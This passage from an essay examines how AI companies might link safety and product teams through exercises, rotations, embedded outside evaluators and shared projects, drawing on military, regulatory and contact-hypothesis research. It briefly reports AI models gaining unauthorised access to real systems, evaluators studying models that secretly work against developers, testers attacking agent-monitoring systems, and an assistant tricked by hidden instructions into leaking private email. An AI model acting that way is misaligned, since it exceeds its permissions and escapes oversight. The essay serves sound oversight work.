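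Suppose the exercise goes badly. The safety engineer tells her boss at 2:05, and he decides to wait for more tests. The engineer on call blames the complaint on user error and closes it. The product manager first hears about the fault at 2:55, and nobody asks what happens with forwarding switched off. At 3:15 the executive learns of a minor problem, and at 3:25 she approves the launch.

The debrief starts right away and takes half an hour. The facilitator puts the timeline on a screen and lets the most junior person speak first, so that she doesn't just agree with the executive. The safety engineer says she thought her boss would tell the product manager. Her boss says he thought she already had. The engineer on call never knew the safety team was testing for leaks, so the complaint meant nothing to him. The executive says she would have waited if she had heard the actual number.

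The participants agree on two changes. Anyone who finds a leak of private data will post the result, with the number of tests, where both teams can see it. The engineer on call will search those results before closing a complaint about a message that the user did not send. Each change gets an owner and a date. A month later the same people face a different fault, because repeating the first one would mostly test their memory.

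A better score on a second exercise would show that the teams had learned to handle the exercise. To test whether the exercise changed how they work, a company with a dozen feature teams could randomly pick six to do it first with their safety colleagues, and have the other six wait half a year. The VHA may have trained its neediest hospitals first, and random selection would avoid that problem. For both groups, the company would record how long real safety concerns took to reach the person deciding on the launch, and how often they came with evidence. With twelve teams, the company could detect only a large difference, so it would have to keep collecting data over many launches.

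## Whether exchanging roles carries knowledge across or weakens judgement

In the invented exercise, the engineer on call closed a customer's complaint because he didn't know what the safety team was testing. A shared page of test results would help only if he understood the tests. A company could therefore have him learn the safety team's work, or do it for a while.

With cross-training, a product team member might spend a day learning how safety staff probe an AI assistant for leaks before returning to his own job. In a temporary posting, he would work for the safety team for perhaps six months. In a long placement, a reviewer sits with a product team for years and judges its work throughout. The risk of capture, in which close contact weakens a person's independent judgement, is probably smallest with a day of training and greatest in a long placement.

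### Learning a colleague's task

The best experiments on cross-training used very small teams. In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, Volpe, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1996) had 80 male students work in pairs on a flight simulation in which each partner had a different job. In some pairs, chosen at random, the students learned both jobs, and in the others they learned only their own. The cross-trained pairs communicated and worked together better, and they scored higher. The training didn't help most when the pairs were busiest, although the researchers had expected it to. A follow-up with Navy recruits in teams of three (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998) did find a larger benefit under a heavy workload.

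In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Effectiveness*, Marks, Sabella, Burke and colleagues (2002) examined why cross-training might help teams. In two experiments with student teams in battle simulations, they compared three depths of training: hearing about a teammate's job, watching someone do it, and practising it. Cross-training gave team members a more similar understanding of how their jobs fitted together. Teams that shared more of this understanding coordinated better, and teams that coordinated better performed better.

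A less encouraging meta-analysis of several kinds of team training (Salas, Nichols and Driskell, 2007) found that practice in coordination contributed most, while cross-training added little. It included few studies, so it is more a reason to keep expectations of cross-training modest than to reject it.

At an AI company, cross-training, like joint exercises, would probably help more with alarms and handovers than with disputes over a launch. An engineer who has spent an afternoon trying to make the assistant leak a private email will recognise a serious complaint. The training also takes only a day, so a company loses little by trying it.

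### When a group listens to a newcomer

A role exchange should teach the receiving team as well as the person who moves. A safety researcher who joins a product team may know a better way to test the product, but this helps only if her new colleagues adopt it.

Kane, Argote and Levine (2005), in *Knowledge transfer between groups via personnel rotation*, studied this with groups of three students who folded paper boats on a small production line. Each group learned a routine, and then one member moved to a group that had learned a different one. Some newcomers brought a better routine than the group's own and others a worse one. To make some groups feel like parts of one larger group, the researchers used things like a common name, mixed seating and joint rewards. Other groups had separate names and sat apart.

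Groups with a shared identity were much more likely to adopt a newcomer's routine if it was better than theirs. Groups without one mostly kept their own routine, even when the newcomer's would have helped them make more boats.

*Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential* (Kane, 2010) reports a further experiment in which a member again moved from one group to another. Shared identity mattered particularly when the merits of the newcomer's routine were hard to see. The merits of safety advice are often hard to see because it is hard to document an accident that never happened.

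Shared identity could also make people too willing to agree. On her *knowledge transfer* page, Kane writes that most psychologists used to think it led people to adopt their own group's opinions blindly. She argues that it makes them consider a newcomer's knowledge properly, and the 2005 results fit this, since groups took up good routines more readily than bad ones. But those groups could check whether a routine worked by counting the boats they made. If a product team persuades a visiting safety researcher that a fault is too rare to matter, she may not learn for months whether that was true. A company therefore has more reason to expect that shared identity will help a product team listen to her than that it will leave her own judgement intact.

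### Compulsory postings in the US armed forces

Real postings last longer than an experiment and can determine whether a career succeeds. Before 1986, ambitious American officers tended to avoid joint posts, in which people from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines plan and run operations together. Officers in joint posts still depended on their own service for promotion, so they had good reason to defend its interests. They also often fell behind colleagues who had stayed within their service.

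The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 generally required officers to complete a joint posting, often of about three years, before they could become a general or an admiral. Congress also expected the services to promote officers on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, at least as fast as those at their own headquarters. This made it harder for a service to quietly punish officers for taking joint postings.

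The services were slow to comply. The General Accounting Office's *Joint Officer Development Has Improved, but a Strategic Approach Is Needed* (2002) found that more new generals and admirals had joint experience in 2001 than in 1995, but one in four were still promoted without it, through a waiver. There was also some doubt about which posts should count as joint. RAND's *Who Is Joint?* (1996) re-examined the official list according to how much joint work each post involved, since an officer could hold a post with the right title and learn little about the other services.

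These assessments cover who held which post but don't show whether the postings made the services fight better together. Many people credit the Act for the good coordination in the 1991 Gulf War, but it applied to every service at once and also changed the chain of command, so no one can isolate the effect of the postings.

The promotion rule is still worth copying. If a safety researcher spends six months in a product team and returns to find her colleagues promoted past her, the next person will refuse to go. As with embedded staff, the head of safety should write her review, after asking the product team for facts about what she did.

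### McChrystal's exchanges

General Stanley McChrystal describes a more flexible scheme in *Team of Teams* (2015), a book about the special operations task force he led in Iraq. The task force combined elite units that trusted their own members and few others. McChrystal had some of the soldiers who carried out raids spend six months in another unit, so an Army commando might join a team of Navy SEALs or intelligence analysts. Units objected at first, but they wanted to impress their rivals, so they sent some of their best people. These people made friends in their host units and spoke well of them when they came back.

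McChrystal also changed how the task force chose liaison officers, who represented it at embassies and at agencies such as the CIA. Units had tended to fill these jobs with people they could spare, but he wanted people they would miss, because a partner agency would soon notice if a liaison officer knew little or had no influence within the task force.

The task force went from fewer than 20 raids a month in 2004 to about 300 in 2006. But this is a commander's account of his own success, and it has no comparison group. In the same years he also opened the daily briefing to thousands of people, gave junior officers more authority and got more aerial surveillance. The number of raids is also a measure of activity, and it includes any raids on the wrong house.

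His advice on whom to send is plausible even without that figure. A busy product manager who has to lend someone to the safety team will be tempted to lend the engineer he needs least, and the safety team will then judge product engineers in general by that one person and conclude that they are not much use.

### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

In 2026 Anthropic moved far more people than a normal exchange would, mainly in one direction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in early April its security team began directing a company-wide push to strengthen its defences. The push took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that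 its older access controls were not built for.

About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) or reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards good results) to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

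The exit criteria are probably the most useful detail. If a posting lasts a fixed three months, people can wait it out and may leave the work half finished. Under Anthropic's rule, a team that wanted to return to its own projects had to finish the security work first. A team in a hurry may still push for a generous reading of the criteria, so someone outside the team should decide whether it has met them.

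The move began more than three months before Anthropic disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and most teams had finished before the disclosure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, gives the correct starting month but wrongly lists the move among the company's remedies for those incidents. In April the company also froze changes to its training environments, which was a separate effort.

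Anthropic says the push's results include fewer people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. But the company admits that the work missed evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran. The July incidents happened in a third party's test environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. The company says its internal security did not contribute to them.

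This suggests that moving many people at once has limits. An extra 150 engineers can fix weaknesses already on the list, but they won't necessarily notice the ones missing from it. A few safety staff who had worked with the outside evaluators might have been more useful for finding those, though this is speculation.

Anthropic's post has no measurements of the exchange itself. To judge whether it carried knowledge across, an outsider would want to know whether the returning engineers found more security faults in their own products than before, whether they consulted the security team earlier, and whether any such changes lasted. It would also help to know what the company lost by delaying new features. The company could still gather some of this evidence by comparing the teams that took part with similar ones that didn't, although the teams it chose may have differed before the exchange.

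### Reviewers who live near the plant

Anthropic's engineers helped with security work and then left. A reviewer who stays has more time to learn how a team works, but more to lose by upsetting it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with this problem since the late 1970s, when it began stationing *resident inspectors* at nuclear power plants. They live nearby, work at the plant every day and report to the NRC.

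Federal rules require the plant's owner to give the inspectors an office and the same access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC normally has at least two resident inspectors at a site and limits each inspector's stay there to seven years. Its managers also visit to check that inspectors remain objective.

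The NRC's seven-year limit on how long an inspector can stay at one plant is a compromise. A plant has thousands of pumps, valves and procedures, and a new inspector needs time to learn which noises are normal. But an inspector may also form social ties with the plant's engineers, for example through their children's school, and these could weaken the inspector's judgement. The NRC did not set the limit by comparing plants with different limits, so it reflects an experienced regulator's judgement and does not show that inspectors become unreliable in the eighth year.

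Moving inspectors can also leave gaps in oversight. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors had missed the damage for years. The NRC reviewed its own performance and found, among other problems, that the plant had been short of a resident inspector for part of that time. A company that rotates reviewers should have the new one start before the old one leaves.

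### What happens to bank examiners

Large American banks also have government examiners working in their offices. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report, based on interviews, described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and feared speaking up. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. If it can happen that fast, a limit of five or seven years won't prevent it. But this was one person's impression, and examiners may become friendly with bank staff in three weeks without yet being willing to overlook a serious fault.

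*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) provides much stronger evidence on examiners' leniency. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a timetable the banks do not choose. The researchers could therefore compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Where state supervisors were more lenient, banks later failed more often.

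State supervisors seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient to get jobs at banks. An examiner can therefore be too lenient because she worries about what a tough decision would do to the town, even if she seeks no personal favour.

The study supports having a second reviewer from another organisation, though it compares different kinds of supervisor and does not test how long an examiner should stay. If the usual reviewer has become lenient, a successor trained by the same boss may well be lenient too, while a reviewer with different priorities is more likely to disagree. The company can then investigate the disagreement before anything goes wrong.

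### A bribery game

There is experimental evidence on rotation, but it concerns bribes. In *Staff Rotation* (1999), Abbink tested a policy that the German government was introducing for officials in sensitive jobs. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

Students at the University of Bonn played in pairs, one as a firm and one as an official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could pay a small fee to offer the official between 1 and 9 *talers*, the currency of the experiment. If she accepted, she received three times the amount. She then chose between two decisions:

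| | Firm gets | Official gets | Each of the 16 other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Corrupt decision | 56 | 30 | loses 3 |

These figures exclude the bribe. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop.

If a firm and an official meet only once, a selfish official should take the bribe and then decide honestly, because the corrupt decision costs her 6 talers. The firm should expect this and offer nothing. If they keep meeting, she can make the corrupt decision in the hope of another bribe in the next round.

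In an earlier experiment, pairs had stayed together for all 30 rounds. Abbink instead rematched players at random every round. Firms' average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour. The share of corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%.

Later experiments mostly agree that rotation reduces corruption among officials, but not that it reduces bribe offers from firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to rewarding a bribe. Rotation did not change how many firms offered one, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers.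 German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes under rotation.

Abbink's rotation was extreme, since no company could replace its reviewers before every decision. He points out that the experiment leaves out the expense of training and the loss of familiarity with the work. Both would be large at an AI company, where a reviewer may need months to understand how a model was trained. Few reviewers there are likely to take cash bribes. The nearest equivalent is an exchange of small favours, such as an easy review in return for help with next month's tests or a good word about a job.

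Rotation should weaken that kind of exchange because the favour may never be returned. It has less effect on a reviewer who sincerely comes to share the team's view, since she expects nothing in return. It also won't help if a reviewer's reward is a permanent job in the product team, so the company could bar reviewers from joining a team for a year after reviewing it.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

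In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. As of December 2026, Anthropic had given such access to one organisation, while OpenAI had signed agreements for narrower, mostly short assessments.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic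 grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. The daily access is similar, but Anthropic invited METR and could presumably ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspection.

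Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the qualities the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and independence. For example, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Reuters reports that evaluators at this first level need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at a middle level would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

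Accenture, a consulting firm, is a harder case. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They have a point, because a consultant who finds a serious fault in a model could hurt her own firm's sales. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

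OpenAI's four agreements, which it signed on 16 November, differ a good deal. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
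- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two intend to do a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro reports that OpenAI connects these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge it signed in September. The accord calls for independent assessments, which is less than Altman had promised. thezvi welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. The assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the arrangement a retreat.

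Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they can talk to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo's terms also let it publish what an employee said in those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know that something is missing.

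With stays of six weeks or four months, OpenAI's assessors are more likely to learn too little than to become too sympathetic to their hosts. Learning too little was also a problem in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, the three investigators initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

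Short visits can work for a narrow task with a clear measure of success. METR lists two exercises among its publications, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own agents. Testers found new weaknesses in both. But to learn whether managers ignored a warning, an assessor has to find out who gave it, who heard it and what they did next, which takes time and people who will talk to her.

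Since its staff began working inside Anthropic, METR has also published reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report. It would be useful to compare these with its reviews of earlier reports, which it wrote from outside the company, to see whether METR has now found problems that an outsider could not have.

Rotating evaluators would not remove the main source of pressure on them. In Abbink's game, an official who met a new firm every round had no future bribes to protect. An evaluator's future reward is usually another invitation, which goes to the organisation. If Transluce sent six different people in 2027, they would still work for an organisation that wanted OpenAI to invite it back. Goodfire had even more at stake, since The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

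A company could reduce this pressure by agreeing to several years of access that it can't withdraw over an unwelcome finding. A regulator could go further and choose the evaluators itself, as the NRC does. Rotating whole organisations would also help, but few organisations have the skills, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This may make METR less dependent on either company, but a blind spot at METR would affect both.

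Nobody yet knows whether, or how quickly, an embedded evaluator's judgement softens. A company could measure this by having someone outside the project insert a few known faults into the test records that evaluators review, then comparing how many newcomers and long-serving evaluators find. It would also need to compare how seriously the two groups rate the faults, because an evaluator who has grown close to a team may find as many as before but rate them as less serious.

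## Whether shared work produces lasting cooperation

Safety and product engineers might, for example, build a test for leaks of private data together. Such shared work can involve everyone in both teams without anyone changing posts, whereas an evaluator on a six-week visit or an engineer on loan arrives alone among strangers. People who favour embedding expect shared work to make colleagues more willing to help each other afterwards. Psychologists have studied a similar idea for more than seventy years, mostly in groups divided by race, religion or nationality.

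### The contact hypothesis and a summer camp

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that people become less prejudiced against another group when they deal with its members in person. He did not think that just any meeting would do. His *contact hypothesis* came with four conditions:

- The two groups have equal status while they are together.
- They share a goal.
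- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, laws or customs support the contact.

A joint project at an AI company can easily fail to meet these conditions. If product engineers write the plan and safety staff only fill in a form at the end, the two groups do not have equal status. If one team earns praise for finding faults and the other for shipping on time, they do not share a goal. If the chief executive praises the project but promotes only the people who shipped, the joint work lacks full support from leadership.

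In the summer of 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues tested a related idea on 22 boys, aged about 11, at a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups, which spent about a week apart and named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. The staff then held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. Soon the boys were trading insults, burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

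The staff first tried to make peace by bringing the groups together for meals and films, but the boys threw food at each other. Then the staff arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone. The water supply failed, and both groups searched for the fault. A truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start, so all the boys pulled it with a rope. The hostility faded over several days, not after any single problem. By the end, most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus, and the Rattlers spent $5 of prize money on drinks for everyone.

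Sherif's study is weak evidence. He had no comparison camp where the tournament ended and the boys spent another week together without shared tasks, so the hostility might have faded without the broken truck. The staff also hoped for a particular result. *The Lost Boys* (2018), by Gina Perry, uses Sherif's papers and interviews with former campers to show how much the adults steered events.

Perry also describes a camp that Sherif ran a year earlier in New York State. The boys made friends before he split them into two groups, and they stayed friendly even when the staff secretly damaged their belongings, hoping they would blame the other group. Some boys began to suspect the adults, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. In Oklahoma he kept the two groups apart from the start.

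A company might learn more from the New York camp. It is weak evidence, since it was only one camp, that people who know each other before a dispute are harder to turn against each other. That would be a reason to start shared work long before a launch.

### What happens while people work together

A 2006 meta-analysis by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies of contact between groups and concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice. But *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) points out that 95% of these studies did not assign people to contact at random. People with little prejudice are more likely to seek out members of other groups, so people with more contact would look more tolerant even if contact had no effect.

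Paluck and colleagues found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Four field experiments, some too recent for that review, are especially useful here because participants lived, trained or played together for weeks.

In *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021) studied army recruits in Norway during eight weeks of boot camp in 2014. Squads of about six people trained together and shared a room. Three battalions assigned recruits to squads at random, which put women in 57 of the 153 rooms. The main sample had 781 men and 119 women.

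Before boot camp, 63% of the men disagreed with the claim that teams perform better when everyone is the same sex. By the end, this had fallen to 52% in the all-male squads, but it was about 13 percentage points higher in the mixed squads. So working with women mostly stopped the men's opinion of mixed teams from getting worse. It also made them more likely to say that men and women should share housework equally.

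Mixed squads did not seem to hurt the men's work. Men in mixed squads felt as well prepared and as satisfied as men in all-male squads, and the army was at least as likely to promote them.

Paluck and colleagues describe a study in which Scacco and Warren (2018) randomly assigned young Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria to mixed or single-religion computer classes for 16 weeks. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in them discriminated less than men in the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes increased discrimination compared with taking no class.

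If departments work the same way, a safety team and a product team that are kept apart may grow more suspicious of each other, because each hears only its own side's complaints. Shared work might then be worth doing even if it never makes the teams friendlier than they were at the start.

### Teammates and opponents

Safety and product teams can meet every day and still feel like opponents. A launch review can feel as if one team is trying to get the product through and the other is trying to stop it.

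Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, separated these two kinds of contact. He recruited 1,261 young men from different castes in rural India and randomly chose 800 of them to play in month-long cricket leagues. Some joined single-caste teams and others joined mixed teams. He also assigned opponents at random, so some men played mostly against men from other castes and others mostly against men from their own.

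Men who had teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, traded more efficiently with other castes and favoured their own caste less. Having opponents from other castes generally had the opposite effect on friendship and trade, but taking part in a league did more good than harm overall. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Lowe recommended giving people small group projects with "shared goals where they can succeed and fail together".

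Someone has to challenge the launch, so not every meeting between safety and product teams can be cooperative. But a company can have the teams work together before the launch review. A product manager who has already built a test with a safety engineer has seen the engineer solve a problem, and may find it easier to believe that her objection is sincere.

### What remains after the work ends

After boot camp, Norway's recruits joined new squads whose members no longer shared a room and could spend evenings and weekends away from the base. Six months later, Dahl and colleagues found no difference in attitudes toward mixed teams between men who had been in mixed squads at boot camp and men who had been in all-male ones. The men from mixed squads had at first gone into military jobs with more women than the other men had, but this difference did not carry over to the courses, occupations or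 workplaces they chose after leaving the army.

About half of the recruits had not answered the questions by six months, and the results could not rule out a modest lasting effect. But recruits from mixed squads were no more likely than others to drop out of the surveys, so the missing answers probably don't explain why the gap closed.

The effects of a soccer league in Iraq, which Mousa describes in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, lasted longer. The Islamic State had driven the Christian and Muslim players from their homes, and many Christians believed their Muslim neighbours had helped it. Mousa recruited 42 Christian amateur teams for a two-month league and gave each team three extra players. These players were Muslim for a randomly chosen half of the teams and Christian for the rest.

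Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. They were 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team the next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims at least once a week.

The results in Norway and Iraq may differ partly because the army broke up its squads, while the soccer players could keep meeting at the same field with the same people. Mixing did spread a little in Iraq, where 15% of the mixed teams recruited Muslim players from other teams or from the neighbourhood. The two studies also measured different things. Mousa found large changes in the players' behaviour but little change in several of their opinions, including how comfortable they were with Muslim neighbours, while the Norwegian survey six months later asked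 only about opinions.

This is a reason for companies to prefer recurring shared work. If safety and product engineers build a leak test in March and then never need each other again, any goodwill may be gone by September. Meeting every month to add new attacks to the test would give them a reason to keep talking. Dahl and colleagues also think the effects they found might have lasted if the contact had continued throughout military service.

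### Whether cooperation extends to strangers

Only a few people can take part in most joint projects. If ten of a company's 300 product engineers work on one, the company would like the other 290 to benefit too, or at least for the ten to trust safety staff they have never met.

Mousa tested something like this and found no clear benefit. She invited all the players to a mixed dinner and gave them vouchers for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city about 40 minutes away by car. Christians from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to attend the dinner or use the vouchers. She notes that driving to Mosul takes more time, money and nerve than voting for a fellow player, so the players may have become friendlier to strangers in ways these demanding tests could not detect. Players on the most successful mixed teams treated Muslim strangers better, but this finding comes from an exploratory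 analysis.

*The Impact of College Diversity on Behavior Toward Minorities*, by Carrell, Hoekstra and West, is a more encouraging study of the US Air Force Academy. The academy placed first-year students at random in squadrons, each with about 30 students from their year, who lived, ate, studied and trained together. After that year, it moved them at random to new squadrons, where they had to choose a roommate. The study measured how often white men chose a black roommate, excluding men whose new squadron included a black student from their old one.

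In their second year, 6.7% of the white men had a black roommate. The chance was about 1.6 percentage points higher when the high school records of the black students in their first squadron were one standard deviation better. Having more black students in the squadron made no clear difference overall, but for white men from states with small black populations, each additional black student raised the chance by about 2 percentage points.

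Experience with one set of people affected how these men treated another set a year later. Uncomfortably, the white students seem to have judged new classmates partly by the abilities of other people of the same race. Colleagues at a company may judge departments the same way. If the safety team sends someone careless to a joint project, the product engineers may expect less of the whole team. McChrystal saw the same danger with his liaison officers.

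In Norway, men who had shared a squad with women were no more likely than others to say that women were as good as men at leading larger units or foreign operations. The women in their squads were ordinary recruits, and most of the senior leaders these men met were male. Similarly, a product engineer who enjoys working with a junior safety engineer may not come to trust the head of safety, who argues with executives about the launch, any more than before.

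A company also has to choose between many short contacts and a few long ones. VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* describes an experiment in India by Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis (2024) comparing the two. Meeting many members of another group corrected people's mistaken beliefs about it, while spending a long time with one member built social and economic ties. Neither benefit fully extended to the rest of the group. If product engineers mistakenly think that the safety team objects to everything, short meetings with several of its members may be enough. If they need someone they can call at night, one long project with a single member will probably help more.

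### The overall size of the effect

Experiments with large effects attract attention, and researchers may not publish disappointing ones. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) tried to avoid this problem by combining only experiments whose main outcomes were preregistered, 41 in total. The average effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, which means the average person who had contact with another group would be less prejudiced than about 54% of those who had none. Paluck and colleagues had earlier estimated an effect of about 0.4, which corresponds to about 66%.

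Lowe also found that face-to-face programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions worked no better than others. Pettigrew and Tropp had likewise concluded that the conditions were not essential. But these comparisons are between different programmes, and those that met the conditions may have faced harder problems. Paluck and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested the conditions systematically. Lowe's cricket leagues are stronger evidence about cooperation in particular because he randomly varied each player's teammates and opponents.

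Allport's conditions are therefore still sensible advice for planning a joint project, but meeting all four doesn't guarantee a large effect.

### Why departments are different

Prejudice in Allport's sense usually includes a false or unfair belief about a group, and contact may weaken it by showing that the belief is wrong. An engineer who dislikes the safety team is not prejudiced in this sense. A product manager may understand the safety team well and still object to a two-week delay that could lose her a customer, and getting to know the safety engineer will not make that loss less likely.

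Departments also differ from castes and religions in ways that could make contact work better. People choose their jobs and can change them. Safety researchers and product engineers often have similar degrees, use the same tools and eat in the same canteen. If contact slightly improved relations between Christians and Muslims in a country recovering from war, it might help more between safety and product teams, which have no history of violence. It might also help less, because they already have plenty of contact.

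Thirteen of the 27 experiments that Paluck and colleagues reviewed used college students, and none measured the effects of interracial contact on anyone over 25. Contact may influence a vice president with twenty years of experience less than a recruit in his first weeks away from home.

Sherif's groups of boys at Robbers Cave had no history, and they fought because only one group could win the prizes. In this respect, they were more like departments than the Iraqi players were. Safety and product teams may likewise compete for computing power, new staff and the chief executive's attention. Where this competition causes the friction, the company should first change how it allocates these resources. It could, for example, reserve computing power for safety tests so that running one does not slow a product engineer's work.

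Success also means something different here than in prejudice research, where there is little reason to worry that people will become too friendly. A shared identity may help the product team listen, as it helped participants in the boat-folding experiments, but the safety team must still be able to disappoint friends on the product team.

### Liking each other and wanting the same result

Psychologists distinguish two main kinds of *cohesion*, the forces that hold a group together. A group has *social cohesion* when its members like each other and *task cohesion* when they are committed to the same goal. A team can have either without the other. Friends may happily spend an afternoon talking while their project falls behind, and surgeons who cannot stand each other may still work hard to save the patient.

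Soldiers have long argued about which kind matters more in battle. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, researchers for a US Army study asked soldiers why they had fought, and many said they did it for their comrades. The researchers concluded that emotional bonds between soldiers were very important. MacCoun, Kier and Belkin (2006) disagreed in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation in Combat?* They argued that people are often wrong about their own motives, and that decades of research had linked military performance to a shared commitment to the job but had found little evidence that soldiers also needed to like each other.

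The argument had political consequences because opponents of letting openly gay people serve in the US armed forces said doing so would damage cohesion. Belkin was a prominent critic of the ban, which is a reason to check the claim against research by people outside the dispute.

*Cohesion and Performance in Groups* (Beal, Cohen and colleagues, 2003), a meta-analysis of studies of many kinds of groups, found that liking among members, commitment to the task and pride in the group each had its own link with performance. Liking therefore probably matters to some degree. Cohesion was more closely linked to how people behaved than to the results they achieved, and its link with performance was stronger when members depended heavily on each other's work.

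These are mostly correlations, so, as with Lawrence and Lorsch's plastics firms, success may have brought people together and not the reverse.

Even so, a company with money for only one activity should choose a joint project over a party. A project can build both kinds of cohesion, because people may come to like each other while they work, whereas a party gives them no task to commit to. The boys in Sherif's study did not make peace over meals and films, and the research on team building was similarly discouraging. A dinner is cheap, though, and may help a shy engineer learn whom to call.

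Choosing the shared goal takes more care than choosing between a dinner and a project. Suppose both teams commit to launching the email assistant on Thursday. They work late, help each other and become close. On Wednesday a safety engineer finds that the assistant sometimes forwards private messages. To warn the others, she has to let down people she likes, and task cohesion makes this harder because she also has to give up a goal she has worked for herself.

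It would be safer to make the product and safety teams jointly responsible for finding out how often the assistant leaks. Product engineers could supply realistic emails, based on how customers use the service, and safety engineers could write the hidden instructions that a stranger might put in them. Neither team could build a good test alone. They would agree on the highest acceptable leak rate before running the test. The project would succeed if it produced a reliable answer, even one that delayed the launch. Somebody who didn't work on the test should review the result, because its builders may be too proud of it to notice what it misses.

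### Anthropic's month-long freeze

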